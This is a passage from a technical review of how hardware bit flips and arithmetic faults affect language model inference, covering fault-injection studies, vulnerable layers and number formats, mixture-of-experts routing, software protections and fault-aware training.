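### Steps that decide a long answer

Testing a flip at one random step understates the risk to a long answer. HumanEval allows answers of up to 512 tokens, and many of those steps don't affect whether the program works. Huang and colleagues therefore injected faults at chosen steps from the 2nd to the 64th, and found that Phi recovered less often from faults at the early steps.

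They then injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64 while the model answered a single maths problem. At most steps nearly all the answers stayed correct, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the sensitive steps produce the numbers in a calculation and the others produce filler words. They saw similar patterns in other problems but did not systematically identify the critical tokens.

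Sun and colleagues found that models can often recover from errors in their written reasoning. They asked two models to solve GSM8K problems with and without it. Computation faults during the reasoning barely changed the final answers, and the models also lost less accuracy to weight faults when they reasoned first. A model has no later step in which to correct an error in the final answer.

Another way to recover is beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and chooses the one with the best total score. A wrong token usually lowers its candidate's score, so an undamaged text can still be chosen. In Sun and colleagues' tests, beam search clearly helped two models trained specially for translation and summarising. Keeping two candidates gave most of the benefit, and keeping more only took longer.

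In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in weights at set error rates and sorted the damaged answers into four groups: meaningless tokens, a switch of language, faulty logic and stopping too early. On competition maths problems, faulty logic was the most common at low error rates and meaningless tokens at high ones, while the other two groups appeared at rates in between. On programming tasks, all the damaged answers were meaningless tokens at error rates above 10^−9.

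At a rate of 10^−9, about 112 bits flip in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, including about seven top exponent bits. At 10^−12, the lowest rate tested, an average of 0.1 bits flip, so many of the answers with faulty logic at that rate are probably mistakes the model would make without a flip. A single flip can also make a model switch languages. Huang and colleagues saw DeepSeek change from English to Chinese.

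### Two flips in one weight

Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on nine sets of questions, with more than 13 million fault injections. They assumed that error-correcting codes repair single flips in memory, so they simulated memory faults by flipping two bits of the same weight. On average, performance fell by 2.28% of its fault-free level, with drops of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks with written answers.

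The largest drop in accuracy was 13.09%, for Qwen on GSM8K with two flips in a weight. In the LLMFI results, Phi lost at most 3.4% of its fault-free accuracy on the same task. Apart from the choice of model, the gap is probably due to Qwen's use of bfloat16 and to the second flip, which doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit.

Huang and colleagues repeated their prefill test on Phi with two flips per weight. Average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 65.54% without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two, so the loss more than doubled, from 1.57 points to 3.62. They describe this as slightly lower resilience.

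The top exponent bit probably accounts for much of the gibberish too. Sun and colleagues found repeated or meaningless tokens in 13.28% of answers after a memory fault, compared with about 1% after a computation fault. Two random flips in a 16-bit number include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, so nearly every such flip in a weight seems to have produced gibberish.

### Faults in the key-value cache

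Huang and colleagues also flipped bits directly in the stored keys and values. This lowered ARC scores by between 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Phi, less than flipping bits in the weights during the prefill did. Keys and values were about equally sensitive.

They report large differences between layers. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% after faults in the cache of layer 8 and 73.33% after faults in the cache of layer 9. They suggest that some layers store more important context. However, both figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 120 (99 and 88), so each may come from as few as 120 runs, and the nine-point gap could then be largely chance.

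A cache entry can also outlast the answer it was computed for. When many requests begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, keeps one copy of that text's keys and values for all of them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped one bit in the value vectors of such a shared block. They mainly tested Qwen3-8B, with bfloat16 numbers and answers of up to 128 tokens. The table gives the results for five of the 16 bit positions, with 150 runs per position.

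| Flipped bit | Answers that changed | Runs that collapsed into incoherent text |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 |
| Sign | 45.9% | 0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 |
| Top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 |

Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes a number by less than 1%, yet one answer in five changed. Two candidate tokens probably have almost equal scores at some of the 128 steps, so a tiny error can swap their order and change the text that follows. Most of the changed answers still read well, and many differ only in detail. In one, the atom named as an example changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen". The percentages therefore can't be compared with the accuracy losses from LLMFI, which count only wrong answers.

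Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 more requests through each corrupted block, and the share of changed answers stayed level. Requests with a different opening text were unaffected. They then stored a digital fingerprint of each block and checked it each time the block was reused, which caught all 120 flips in their test. The server recomputes any block found to be corrupted.

### Do later blocks correct errors?

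Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the activations of one block at a time while the model chose its first token. Phi scored 81.26% to 82.21% on ARC when the fault was in one of the first 29 blocks, and 80.16% to 80.39% when it was in one of the last three. They conclude that later blocks correct errors from earlier ones, and that too few blocks follow the last few to correct their errors.

The fault-free score is 85.20%. A fault in an early block lowers it by three to four points, and a fault in one of the last three blocks lowers it by one or two points more. The scores for faults in the first 29 blocks differ by less than a point, which suggests that moderate errors disappear within a few blocks while very large ones persist to the end. The residual path would produce this pattern because it carries a huge wrong value past every later block. If every block instead corrected part of an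 error, a fault in block 1 should do much less harm than one in block 28.

### Why the down-projection is fragile

The part of the last block most vulnerable to faults was the down-projection (Down), which narrows a token's row at the end of the feed-forward stage. Faults in its output cut accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points, to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma. The product that widens the row at the start of that stage was the least vulnerable.

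Huang and colleagues explain this by saying that widening spreads an error over more numbers and averages it out, while narrowing concentrates it. But LLMFI flips a bit in a product's output, after all the sums are done, so the product's own width can't average out the error. An error in the widening product's output does pass through Down afterwards, which spreads it over the whole row.

The results in *FT2* make it possible to separate the effect of width from that of position. *FT2* protected every matrix product except one and counted the wrong answers that remained. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, between 0.29% and 0.38% of answers were wrong when the query, key or widening product was left unprotected. Between 0.75% and 1.82% were wrong when the value product, the output projection (O) or the narrowing product was left unprotected.

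The products for queries, keys and values all have the same shape, and O does not change the width. In Llama-style models, *FT2* also classifies Up as critical and Gate as not, though both widen the row by the same amount. Width therefore can't be the main cause. Under *FT2*'s rule, a product is critical if no scaling step or activation function comes between it and the next product. Gate's output passes through an activation function, and queries and keys pass through the scaling of the attention scores.

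The positions of O and Down in the block explain their fragility even better, because both write directly to the residual path. They were also the most fragile products in the ReaLM tests, but V and Up tolerated errors well there. The chip in those tests converts each result to int8, which limits the size of an error in V or Up before it can spread. Float16 allows much larger errors.

### Bit positions and number formats

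When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an activation during the prefill, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.00% without faults to 62.79%. For the other bits, they report accuracies from 80.46% to 92.89%. The upper figure is implausible, because the flips would have to correct more than half of Phi's wrong answers even if they spoiled no right ones.

The figure of 92.89 remains unexplained and should not be relied on. The obvious guess, that it is a misprint for 82.89, conflicts with the main results. If no bit position scored above 82.89%, the average over all 16 could be at most 81.6%, but the main experiment gave 82.71% for the same kind of fault. A few positions must therefore have scored higher, unless the two experiments differed in some way.

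Flips in the top exponent bit may account for nearly all the accuracy lost to prefill activation faults. If flips in the other 15 bits did no harm on average, the figure for the top exponent bit would imply an overall accuracy of 82.7%, almost exactly the result of the main experiment.

Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most fault-tolerant number format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues found the same order for the three floating-point formats. Their 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen kept almost 100% of their fault-free accuracy after two bit flips in a weight.

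The order of the formats mostly follows the worst error that one flip can cause, which is smallest in integers, larger in float16, and largest in float32 and bfloat16, whose exponents are the same size. Float32 did better than bfloat16 because a random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32 in float32 and one time in 16 in bfloat16. This advantage depends on flipping one bit per run. At a fixed bit error rate, a float32 number gets twice as many flips as a bfloat16 number, so the top exponent bit flips equally often in both.

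### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative feed-forward networks, the experts, in each block and sends each token to only a few of them. A small matrix product, the router, makes the choice. *AxMoE* (2026), a study of approximate multipliers, gives the general form

y = Σ_i G_i(x) E_i(x), with G(x) = softmax(Wx)

where x is the token's row, W the router's weights and E_i(x) the output of expert i. Many models keep only the experts with the highest scores and skip the rest.

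Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model of 41.9 billion weights from the same series. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost from one bit flip.

| Fault | ARC, dense model | ARC, experts | BoolQ, dense model | BoolQ, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, prefill | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Activation, first token | 3.44 | 2.59 | 4.65 | 3.87 |
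| Weight, prefill | 1.38 | 0.66 | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| Weight, first token | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The two models did about equally well under activation faults, but the one with experts lost less performance under weight faults. Huang and colleagues point out that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in these tasks, so a flip in any other expert had no effect. The advantage is modest, with a loss 1.1 to 2.1 times smaller, and the model with experts has 11 times as many weights, so it would get 11 times as many flips at the same bit error rate.

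Sun and colleagues compared an eight-expert Llama model with its dense counterpart and found a small difference in the other direction on multiple-choice tasks, including ARC. The expert model did better on translation and on questions about a text. They reason that a faulty expert handles about a quarter of the prompt's tokens, and that attention then spreads its errors to the rest. A multiple-choice answer depends on that single pass over the prompt, whereas in a longer answer many later tokens never go to the faulty expert. The studies used different models and flipped different numbers of bits, and both found small effects, so the question is still open for multiple-choice tasks.

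A small error in the router's scores can also change which experts the model uses, because the router either selects an expert or skips it. Suppose it selects two experts and the three highest scores are 1.30, 0.82 and 0.80. An error that raises the third score by 0.03 replaces the second expert with the third. Huang and colleagues call the router highly sensitive but note that random faults rarely hit it because it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

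When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in router weights during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs. The translated text changed in 47.4% of those runs, or about 37% of all runs. The BLEU translation score fell by only 2.1%, close to the average loss for all faults in their study.

One reason may be that the experts near the cutoff can often substitute for each other. *HDA-MoE* (2026), a paper on hardware for such models, reports that replacing a chosen expert other than the top one with a lower-ranked expert left the layer's output very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.949 (1 means the same direction). Replacing the top expert changed the output more.

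It is also hard to predict which changes of expert do harm. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) examines small errors caused by storing the cache in 4 bits, rather than hardware faults. The gap between router scores was a fair predictor of when the choice of expert would change, but no better than chance at predicting whether the change would do harm.

### Four software protections

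Huang and colleagues propose four protections that need no new hardware. The table gives their measurements.

| Protection | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Down in int8 | Under first-token faults, Phi gains 1.25 points on ARC and 2.39 on BoolQ | Fault-free accuracy falls by 0.81 and 1.07 points |
| Checksums on O and Down only | Recovers 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy | 31% to 32% of the matrix arithmetic that full checksums would cover |
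| Generate the first token twice and compare | Detects 82.20% of the faults that lower accuracy | The first token takes 3.37% longer |
| Put more worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy on ARC under faults rises from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten | A longer prompt |

Using int8 for Down helps the runs that contain a fault but lowers accuracy in all the others. By these figures, it raises overall accuracy on ARC only if at least 39% of answers suffer a first-token fault, and on BoolQ only if at least 31% do, which are both far above real fault rates.

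Checksums look more useful. The overhead figure is the share of a block's multiplications that O and Down perform, so it does not measure running time, and the system must still recompute the result when it detects an error. But protecting less than a third of the arithmetic removed most of the damage, which again suggests that most of the damage comes from faults in the two products that write into the residual path.

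Generating the first token twice misses many errors in the cache, because both passes read the same corrupted entries and can produce the same wrong token. It also can't detect faults at later steps. The main experiments on ARC already used ten examples, so the 81.76% figure for adding examples is the unprotected result from the first table.

*FT2* limits the range of outputs for every token after the first. While the model generates the first token, the program records the highest and lowest outputs of each critical product. It then doubles those limits and clips any later outputs that fall outside them. This needs no profiling run on training data, which took up to 217.5 hours with older methods. Across seven models and three sets of questions, the clipping removed 92.92% of the wrong answers that faults caused and added 3.42% to the running time.

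## Faults in GPU instructions during language model inference

LLMFI injects faults into a model's layers, so it corrupts only the model's numbers. In a study released in January 2026 and revised in November, Chai and colleagues instead inject faults into running GPU instructions, where they can also corrupt the addresses and counters that the program uses.

The choice of fault injection method had already made a large difference for image classifiers. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) injected permanent faults into three small networks at both the layer and instruction levels. Layer-level faults never crashed the program, while stuck bits in registers crashed it in up to 47.5% of runs. Layer-level faults changed at most 10% of predictions, and instruction-level faults changed up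 to 31%. The ranking of protections also depended on the method. On ResNet18, the protections Ranger and Adaptive Clipper made little difference to layer-level faults but increased the share of instruction-level faults that changed a prediction.

### Six models on one GPU

Chai and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on an NVIDIA A100. Most of their experiments used 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model. The table's last column gives the share of each model's weights in the output layer (lm_head), which scores every token in the vocabulary. The share is calculated from the layer's dimensions.

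| Model | Weights | Blocks | Share of weights in lm_head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 124 million | 12 | 31% |
| GPT2-large | 774 million | 36 | 8% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 1.23 billion | 16 | 21% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 28 | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.59 billion | 28 | 26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 billion | 28 | 18% |

Chai and colleagues extended *NVBitFI*, a tool that needs no access to a program's source code. The standard version, which Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues adapted for their image networks, changes an instruction's output. The extended version instead flips a bit in a register that the instruction is about to read.

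*MPGemmFI* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that ECC commonly covers a GPU's registers. The injected flips are therefore best understood as representing errors in the circuits that compute or carry the numbers.

### Crashes and silent corruption

Chai and colleagues call a run abnormal if it crashes, hangs or finishes with changed text. Averaged over the six models, 21.7% of runs were abnormal with one flipped bit per run, and 85.6% were abnormal with eight.

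The increase is almost exactly what independent faults would produce, so the faults don't seem to make each other worse. If one fault leaves a run unharmed with probability 0.783, eight independent faults would leave it unharmed with probability 0.783^8, or 14.1%, and 85.9% of runs would be abnormal.

Most of the abnormal runs are crashes. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions in 18,000 runs, or about 1.1%. Combined with the 21.7% figure, this gives roughly 19 crashes for every silent corruption. The table extends these rates to more faults, assuming that the faults are independent and that a crash ends the run.

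| Faults per run | No effect | Silent corruption | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 1.1% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 1.7% | 37.0% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 2.2% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 14.1% | 1.7% | 84.2% |

Silent corruption levels off and then becomes rarer, because more and more of the runs that would have produced wrong text crash first. Chai and colleagues saw it level off in their experiments and gave the same explanation.

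How rare silent corruption is depends partly on what counts as an error. In the gate-level simulations of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, about 25,000 faults silently corrupted the output and 28,000 caused a crash or a hang. The simulations ran small programs and counted any wrong number in output memory as corruption. A language model can compute many slightly wrong numbers and still choose the same tokens. The simulated faults were also permanent, so each could affect a program repeatedly.

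### How a flipped address crashes a program

A program that reads a list of 16-bit numbers finds each one at the address

start + 2 × index

because each number takes two bytes. Suppose the index is 1,000. Flipping bit 3 changes it to 992, so the program reads a number eight places earlier and continues without an alarm. Flipping bit 30 adds about a billion to the index and moves the address by about 2 gigabytes, probably beyond the memory that the program may use, and the GPU stops it.

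A flip can also misalign an address. If the start is 0, the example's address is 2,000, and flipping its lowest bit gives 2,001, but a 16-bit number must start at an even address. This may be why flipping bit 0 of a register crashed 26.4% of runs, compared with an average of about 17% for the low bits that Chai and colleagues tested.

They sorted the crashes by the error messages from the GPU and its software. More than 90% fell into five categories: out-of-range addresses, failed address translations, out-of-range registers, misaligned addresses and illegal operands. GPT2's crashes mostly involved out-of-range addresses, while Llama's and Qwen's more often involved out-of-range registers. The remaining category includes overheating alarms. A flipped bit is unlikely to overheat a GPU, so a few of these failures may have been unrelated to the injected faults.

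Wrong addresses caused 11% of the 200 silent corruptions. In one example, a bit flip changed a number used to work out where to store a result, so the program wrote the correct result to the wrong place. An error like this can overwrite another number and leave an old value where the new one belongs.

### From 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37

The other 89% were numerical errors, and Chai and colleagues trace one of them through the program. The GPU was computing 1/d for a number d of about 5. It first makes a quick estimate r and then improves it with

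r + r(1 − dr)

The estimate was about 0.2, so the correction was close to zero. Just before the GPU added the correction, bit 30 of the register holding r flipped. This is the top exponent bit in float32, so the flip changed the stored exponent from 124 (01111100 in binary) to 252 (11111100). The value grew by a factor of 2^128, from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10^37.

The correction could not repair this error because the GPU had calculated the correction from the correct estimate, so it was still close to zero. A later instruction multiplied the wrong reciprocal by another number and added the product to a third. If the multiplier had been larger than about 5, the product would have exceeded the float32 limit of 3.4 × 10^38 and become infinity. The error changed the model's output without causing a crash.

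Floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent corruptions, but 89% of the corruptions were numerical errors. Integer instructions probably caused much of the difference. The compiled code in Chai and colleagues' examples copies registers with an integer instruction, so a bit flip during a copy could also corrupt a floating-point number.

### The peak at bit 30

Chai and colleagues compared bit positions by flipping every fourth bit from 0 to 28, plus bits 30 and 31, with 500 runs for each position.

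| Bits | Crashes | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 17% on average | below 1% |
| 16 to 28 | 17% to 33% | 0.3% to 1.15% |
| 30 | 18% to 30% | 23.4% for GPT2, 24.2% for Llama 3.2 |
| 31 (sign) | 18% to 30% | far lower than for bit 30 |

Crashes depend much less on the bit position than silent corruption does. A flip in almost any bit can make an address invalid, whereas only a flip in the top exponent bits changes a floating-point number enormously. Even so, about three-quarters of the flips in bit 30 caused no silent corruption. Some of these runs crashed, and in others the register held an integer, or a floating-point number of 2 or more, which the flip shrinks to nearly zero.

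In Llama 3.2, flips in bit 30 caused silent corruption 95.8 times as often as flips in the low bits, which puts the low-bit rate at about 0.25%. If the other 31 bits all had this low rate, a random flip would cause silent corruption about 1.0% of the time, and bit 30 would account for three-quarters of the cases. The same calculation for GPT2 gives a rate of 1.6%, with bit 30 accounting for just under half of the cases. Both rates are close to the 1.1% found with random flips.

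There may be a second peak at bit 14, which Chai and colleagues did not test, though they tested bits 12 and 16. Fang and colleagues explain that the GPU's matrix instructions read registers that each hold two float16 or bfloat16 numbers. Bit 30 is the top exponent bit of one number, and bit 14 is the top exponent bit of the other. Bit 14 was also the most damaging position in LLMFI's float16 results. At least one of Chai and colleagues' programs used such packed numbers, because an instruction in the reciprocal example converts the upper half of a register to 32 bits.

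The peak shows how much damage a flip does but does not account for how often real hardware flips that bit. In the gate-level simulations, faults changed exponent bits less often than any other bits, and about half of the corrupted values were zero, mostly because a fault in the control circuits had stopped an operation. Uniform single flips may therefore exaggerate the share of faults that produce enormous numbers, and a zero in place of a small activation is usually harmless. However, these simulations covered only permanent faults, and a particle strike might produce a different mixture of errors.

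### Instruction and model vulnerability factors

The model vulnerability factor (MVF) is the probability that one fault causes a visible failure, so it is the silent corruption rate plus the crash rate. The instruction vulnerability factor (IVF) is the same probability for a fault in a particular type of instruction. Chai and colleagues estimate the first from the second with

MVF ≈ Σ p_i v_i

where p_i is the share of executed instructions that belong to type i and v_i is the IVF of that type. For example, suppose 60% of a program's instructions fail 10% of the time when hit, 30% fail 30% of the time and 10% fail 60% of the time. The MVF is then 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21, and the rarest type contributes as much as the commonest.

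The most vulnerable instruction types were shifts, logic operations and an instruction for computing addresses, all of which are rare in language models. Floating-point additions and HMMA, the instruction that multiplies small matrices, were among the least vulnerable and among the most common.

In one HMMA step, 32 threads multiply a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 matrix and add the result to a running total, which takes 2,048 multiply-adds. A wrong entry in the first matrix can affect 8 results, and a wrong entry in the second can affect 16. HMMA is resilient, probably because its registers hold numbers rather than addresses, so a bit flip is very unlikely to cause a crash. Most flips also change a number too little to alter the next token.

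The weights p_i are based on instruction counts, but real faults probably depend more on circuit size. In an HMMA step, each thread does 64 multiply-adds, while an ordinary instruction does one. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, computing circuits take up most of the simulated chip's area and so receive most of the faults. HMMA may therefore matter more on a real GPU than its share of the instructions suggests. Fang and colleagues also argue that flipping a bit in HMMA's final output is too crude, since a fault can strike one product within the sum. In their tests on five networks, using a tool that corrupts such partial results, bfloat16 was 3.97 times as vulnerable as float16.

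The estimates tended to be too high. They were within 24% of the measured MVF for every model except Qwen3-1.7B, where the difference was 29.3%. Chai and colleagues attribute the errors to dependencies between instructions, but for a single fault the formula doesn't require instructions to be independent. It is exact if faults hit each instruction type in proportion to how often it runs and every v_i is correct. The errors more likely come from the sampling or from the unmeasured instruction types, which were given the average IVF of similar types.

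### Model size

Within each family, the larger model had the lower MVF, and Qwen3-0.6B had the highest. In January, Chai and colleagues suggested that a fault affects a smaller fraction of a larger model's numbers. This could reduce silent corruption, but it can't explain why larger models crash less, since one bad address stops a program of any size. They may crash less because their bigger matrices keep the GPU running HMMA instructions for longer between address calculations.

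A larger model also has more faults because it does more arithmetic. Llama3.2-3B has 2.6 times as many weights as Llama3.2-1B, so its MVF would have to be roughly 2.6 times lower for faults to affect both models' outputs equally often.

Vulnerability to silent errors alone doesn't vary consistently with model size. Chai and colleagues measured the vulnerability of each part of a model by dividing the number of wrong outputs by the number of runs in which that part's result had changed. By this measure, the larger GPT2 and Qwen3 models were 44% and 46% less vulnerable, while the larger Llama was 15% more vulnerable.

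### The output layer and layer normalisation

By the same measure, lm_head was the most vulnerable part of every model, with a rate above 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention and the feed-forward stage had rates of about 0.03 to 0.06, and layer normalisation generally had a rate below 0.02.

The program picks a token directly from lm_head's scores, so no later layer can reduce an error there. If a bit flip makes one of HMMA's input numbers enormous, it changes 8 or 16 scores, and if any of them become huge and positive, the program picks one of those tokens. When a wrong activation reaches eight scores and each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one error is positive in 255 of 256 cases.

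Normalisation is resilient to faults that occur during the normalisation itself because the residual path carries the correct values around it, and the error has to pass through attention or the feed-forward stage before it can reach them. The earlier finding that normalisation spreads the damage from one huge value to all of a token's features applies to a different case, in which the huge value comes from an earlier product and has already entered the residual path.

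In the January version, Chai and colleagues attributed GPT2's relative resilience to its type of normalisation. GPT2 subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while Qwen3 only divides by the root mean square. The algebra gives this explanation little support. In a vector of 1,024 numbers with one enormous outlier, GPT2's method turns the outlier into √1,023, or 31.98, and Qwen3's into √1,024, or 32. Both reduce the other numbers almost to zero.

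### Differences between tasks

Chai and colleagues also measured how often runs ended correctly on six tasks. Success rates fell most steeply for predicting Wikipedia text and summarising news. GPT2's success rate at predicting Wikipedia text fell from 68.6% to below 10% as the number of faults rose to eight. If 68.6% is the rate for one fault, eight independent faults would lower it to 0.686^8, or 4.9%, so independent faults could account for even this drop.

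The maths problems in GSM8K were the least sensitive, and some models still succeeded in about 60% of runs with eight faults. Sun and colleagues found instead that tasks with more complex reasoning suffered more. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Because instruction-level runs are so slow, Chai and colleagues used only one question for each task scored by accuracy, and chose one that the model always answered correctly without faults. GPT2 solves only 1.14% of GSM8K problems, so its test question can't have been typical.

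Questions that a model reliably answers correctly are probably the hardest to disturb. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) continued their work on shared cache blocks by checking whether the changed answers were wrong. Before injecting any faults, they sampled 16 answers to each question. Among the trivia questions in their larger test, all of the harm occurred in the 11% that had at least one wrong sample.

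### First layers or last blocks

The two studies disagree about which layers are fragile. LLMFI found the weakness in the last three or four blocks. Chai and colleagues found that error rates peaked in the first blocks of several models, with rates close to 0.3 in GPT2-large and in the first block of Llama3.2-3B. GPT2-large had further peaks at blocks 13, 21, 23 and 27, GPT2 had them at blocks 9 and 10, and Qwen3 had only a few isolated ones. GPT2-large received about 139 faults per block (5,000 runs over 36 blocks), so some of the smaller peaks may be due to chance.

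One possible reason the results differ is that the studies define failure differently. LLMFI's layer test counts wrong answers to multiple-choice and yes/no questions, while Chai and colleagues count any changed token as silent corruption. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured both outcomes for the same faults, and the table shows their results for flips in the highest mantissa bit. All the answers were correct before the flip.

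| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA, larger test) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The wording of a long answer changes easily because some candidate tokens are nearly tied in probability, but the conclusion usually stays the same. Even without a fault, processing the requests in different batches changed the text of 11% of the programming answers and made none of them wrong. An error in an early block can spread through the rest of the network, so it may change the wording more often than the conclusion.

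Where and when the fault occurs probably matters as much. LLMFI's layer test flips bits only in the first-token stage, which decides the answer, so a fault in the last block acts almost directly on the scores. Chai and colleagues choose instructions at random from the whole run, and the model may spend most of that run reading the prompt. With a 500-token prompt, the model needs the last feed-forward stage's output for only one token, so faults in that stage have no effect when they hit the other 499. By contrast, a fault in the first block can enter the keys and values of every later block and stay in the cache.

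Errors from outside the blocks may add to the peak in the first block. Chai and colleagues locate a fault by comparing each layer's results with those of a fault-free run, so if a fault corrupts the token embeddings before the first block, the difference may first appear in that block.

Both studies could be right about the faults they injected. Scoring the same runs by both changed tokens and wrong answers, and recording which token each fault hit, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring and how much from which tokens were hit.

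## Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

The language models in the bit-flip experiments were all trained on correct arithmetic. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (October 2026), Trevor McCourt, Ila Fiete and Isaac Chuang of MIT introduced faults during training as well. They trained thousands of Llama-style models, with 7.9 million to 930 million weights, to find out whether larger models tolerate faults better or worse. The work took about 40,000 GPU-hours.

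Each of their simulated faults removes four products from a sum rather than inserting a wrong number. ThUnderVolt similarly skipped the product after one that arrived late. Maras and colleagues also retrained their models, but to keep the sums from reaching the unsafe bits.

### Detecting a wrong sum from its remainder

The experiments assume a low-voltage chip that checks its own arithmetic. Next to each multiply-add, a much smaller circuit does the same calculation on remainders. This works because remainders add and multiply like ordinary numbers.

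Suppose the running sum is 50 and the next four products are 12 × 5, 7 × 3, 4 × 9 and 10 × 2, so the new sum should be 187. When divided by 7, the 50 has a remainder of 1 and the products have remainders of 4, 0, 1 and 6. These add up to 12, which has a remainder of 5, the same as 187. If a late signal flips bit 6, the sum becomes 251, which has a remainder of 6. Because the remainders don't match, the chip discards all four products and passes on the old sum of 50.

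A single flipped bit changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7, so this check always catches it. But flipping bits 6 and 0 together gives 250, which leaves a remainder of 5 and passes. About one in seven random wrong sums would go undetected. Checking more than one remainder lowers that share. The simulation assumes that every error is detected.

The circuit for a multiply-add grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so computing a 3-bit remainder alongside a 12-bit multiplication makes the circuit about 6% larger. Extra remainders can also correct errors, as in *Leveraging Residue Number System for Designing High-Precision Analog Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023). McCourt and colleagues leave correction to the model, because a correcting circuit could easily need more hardware than the multiply-adds.

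The fault rate p is the probability that a block of four products drops out. If each multiply-add fails independently with probability q, then p = 1 − (1 − q)^4, so a p of 0.1 corresponds to a q of about 2.6%. The experiments used 17 values of p from 0 to 0.2. Faults could occur in any matrix product in attention and the feed-forward stage, while normalisation, softmax and the output layer had no faults. Each text sequence had its own random set of dropped blocks, which stayed the same for all its tokens.

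### Ordinary models with dropped blocks

McCourt and colleagues first took models trained without faults and ran them on the faulty arithmetic. They trained one design with 50 million weights eight times on each of eight amounts of text, which spanned a hundredfold range. They measured the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on unseen text.

More training text always lowers the loss when there are no faults. Faults at inference reduce this improvement, and above some fault rate the loss rises with more training. The rise seems to start earlier at higher fault rates.

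Other disturbances have a similar effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in the models with longer training, so perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose with the amount of text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, rounded weights to fewer bits and fitted the added loss with

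C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits left. C, a, b and g are fitted constants, and a and b are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. Their explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight. By the same formula, a larger model trained on the same text loses less.

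### Higher temperature and scrambled scores

A language model converts its scores a_k for the possible next tokens into probabilities

P_k = e^(a_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(a_j/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability over more tokens. Faults raise the effective temperature of ordinary models and also change the scores in ways that no rescaling can undo, so correcting the temperature doesn't fully repair the predictions.

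McCourt and colleagues separate the two effects. They take the fault-free probabilities P and the average probabilities Q over 1,000 random sets of dropped blocks. They then look for P*, the version of P at whichever temperature comes closest to Q. The distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q|P) = Σ Q_k ln(Q_k/P_k), and it splits exactly:

D(Q|P) = D(Q|P*) + D(P*|P)

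The last term is the temperature part and D(Q|P*) is the scrambling part. The split is exact because ln(P*_k/P_k) is a linear function of the score a_k, so its average is the same under Q and P* if the two have the same average score. The best-fitting temperature makes their average scores equal.

Here is an example with three possible tokens, where the best-fitting temperature is about 2.8.

| Token | Score | Fault-free, P | With faults, Q | Rescaled, P* |
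|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 84.4% | 50% | 54.4% |
| B | 1 | 11.4% | 40% | 26.8% |
| C | 0 | 4.2% | 10% | 18.8% |

The total divergence is 0.326, of which 0.271 comes from temperature and 0.055 from scrambling. Scrambling contributes because the faults moved probability mostly to B, while a higher temperature would have given C a larger share.

In the ordinary models, both kinds of damage grew quickly as the fault rate rose from zero, and faster after longer training. Averaging over fault patterns somewhat exaggerates the temperature part. If half the patterns make the model put nearly all its probability on A and the other half make it put nearly all on B, the average is split between A and B even though no single run is.

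### Super weights

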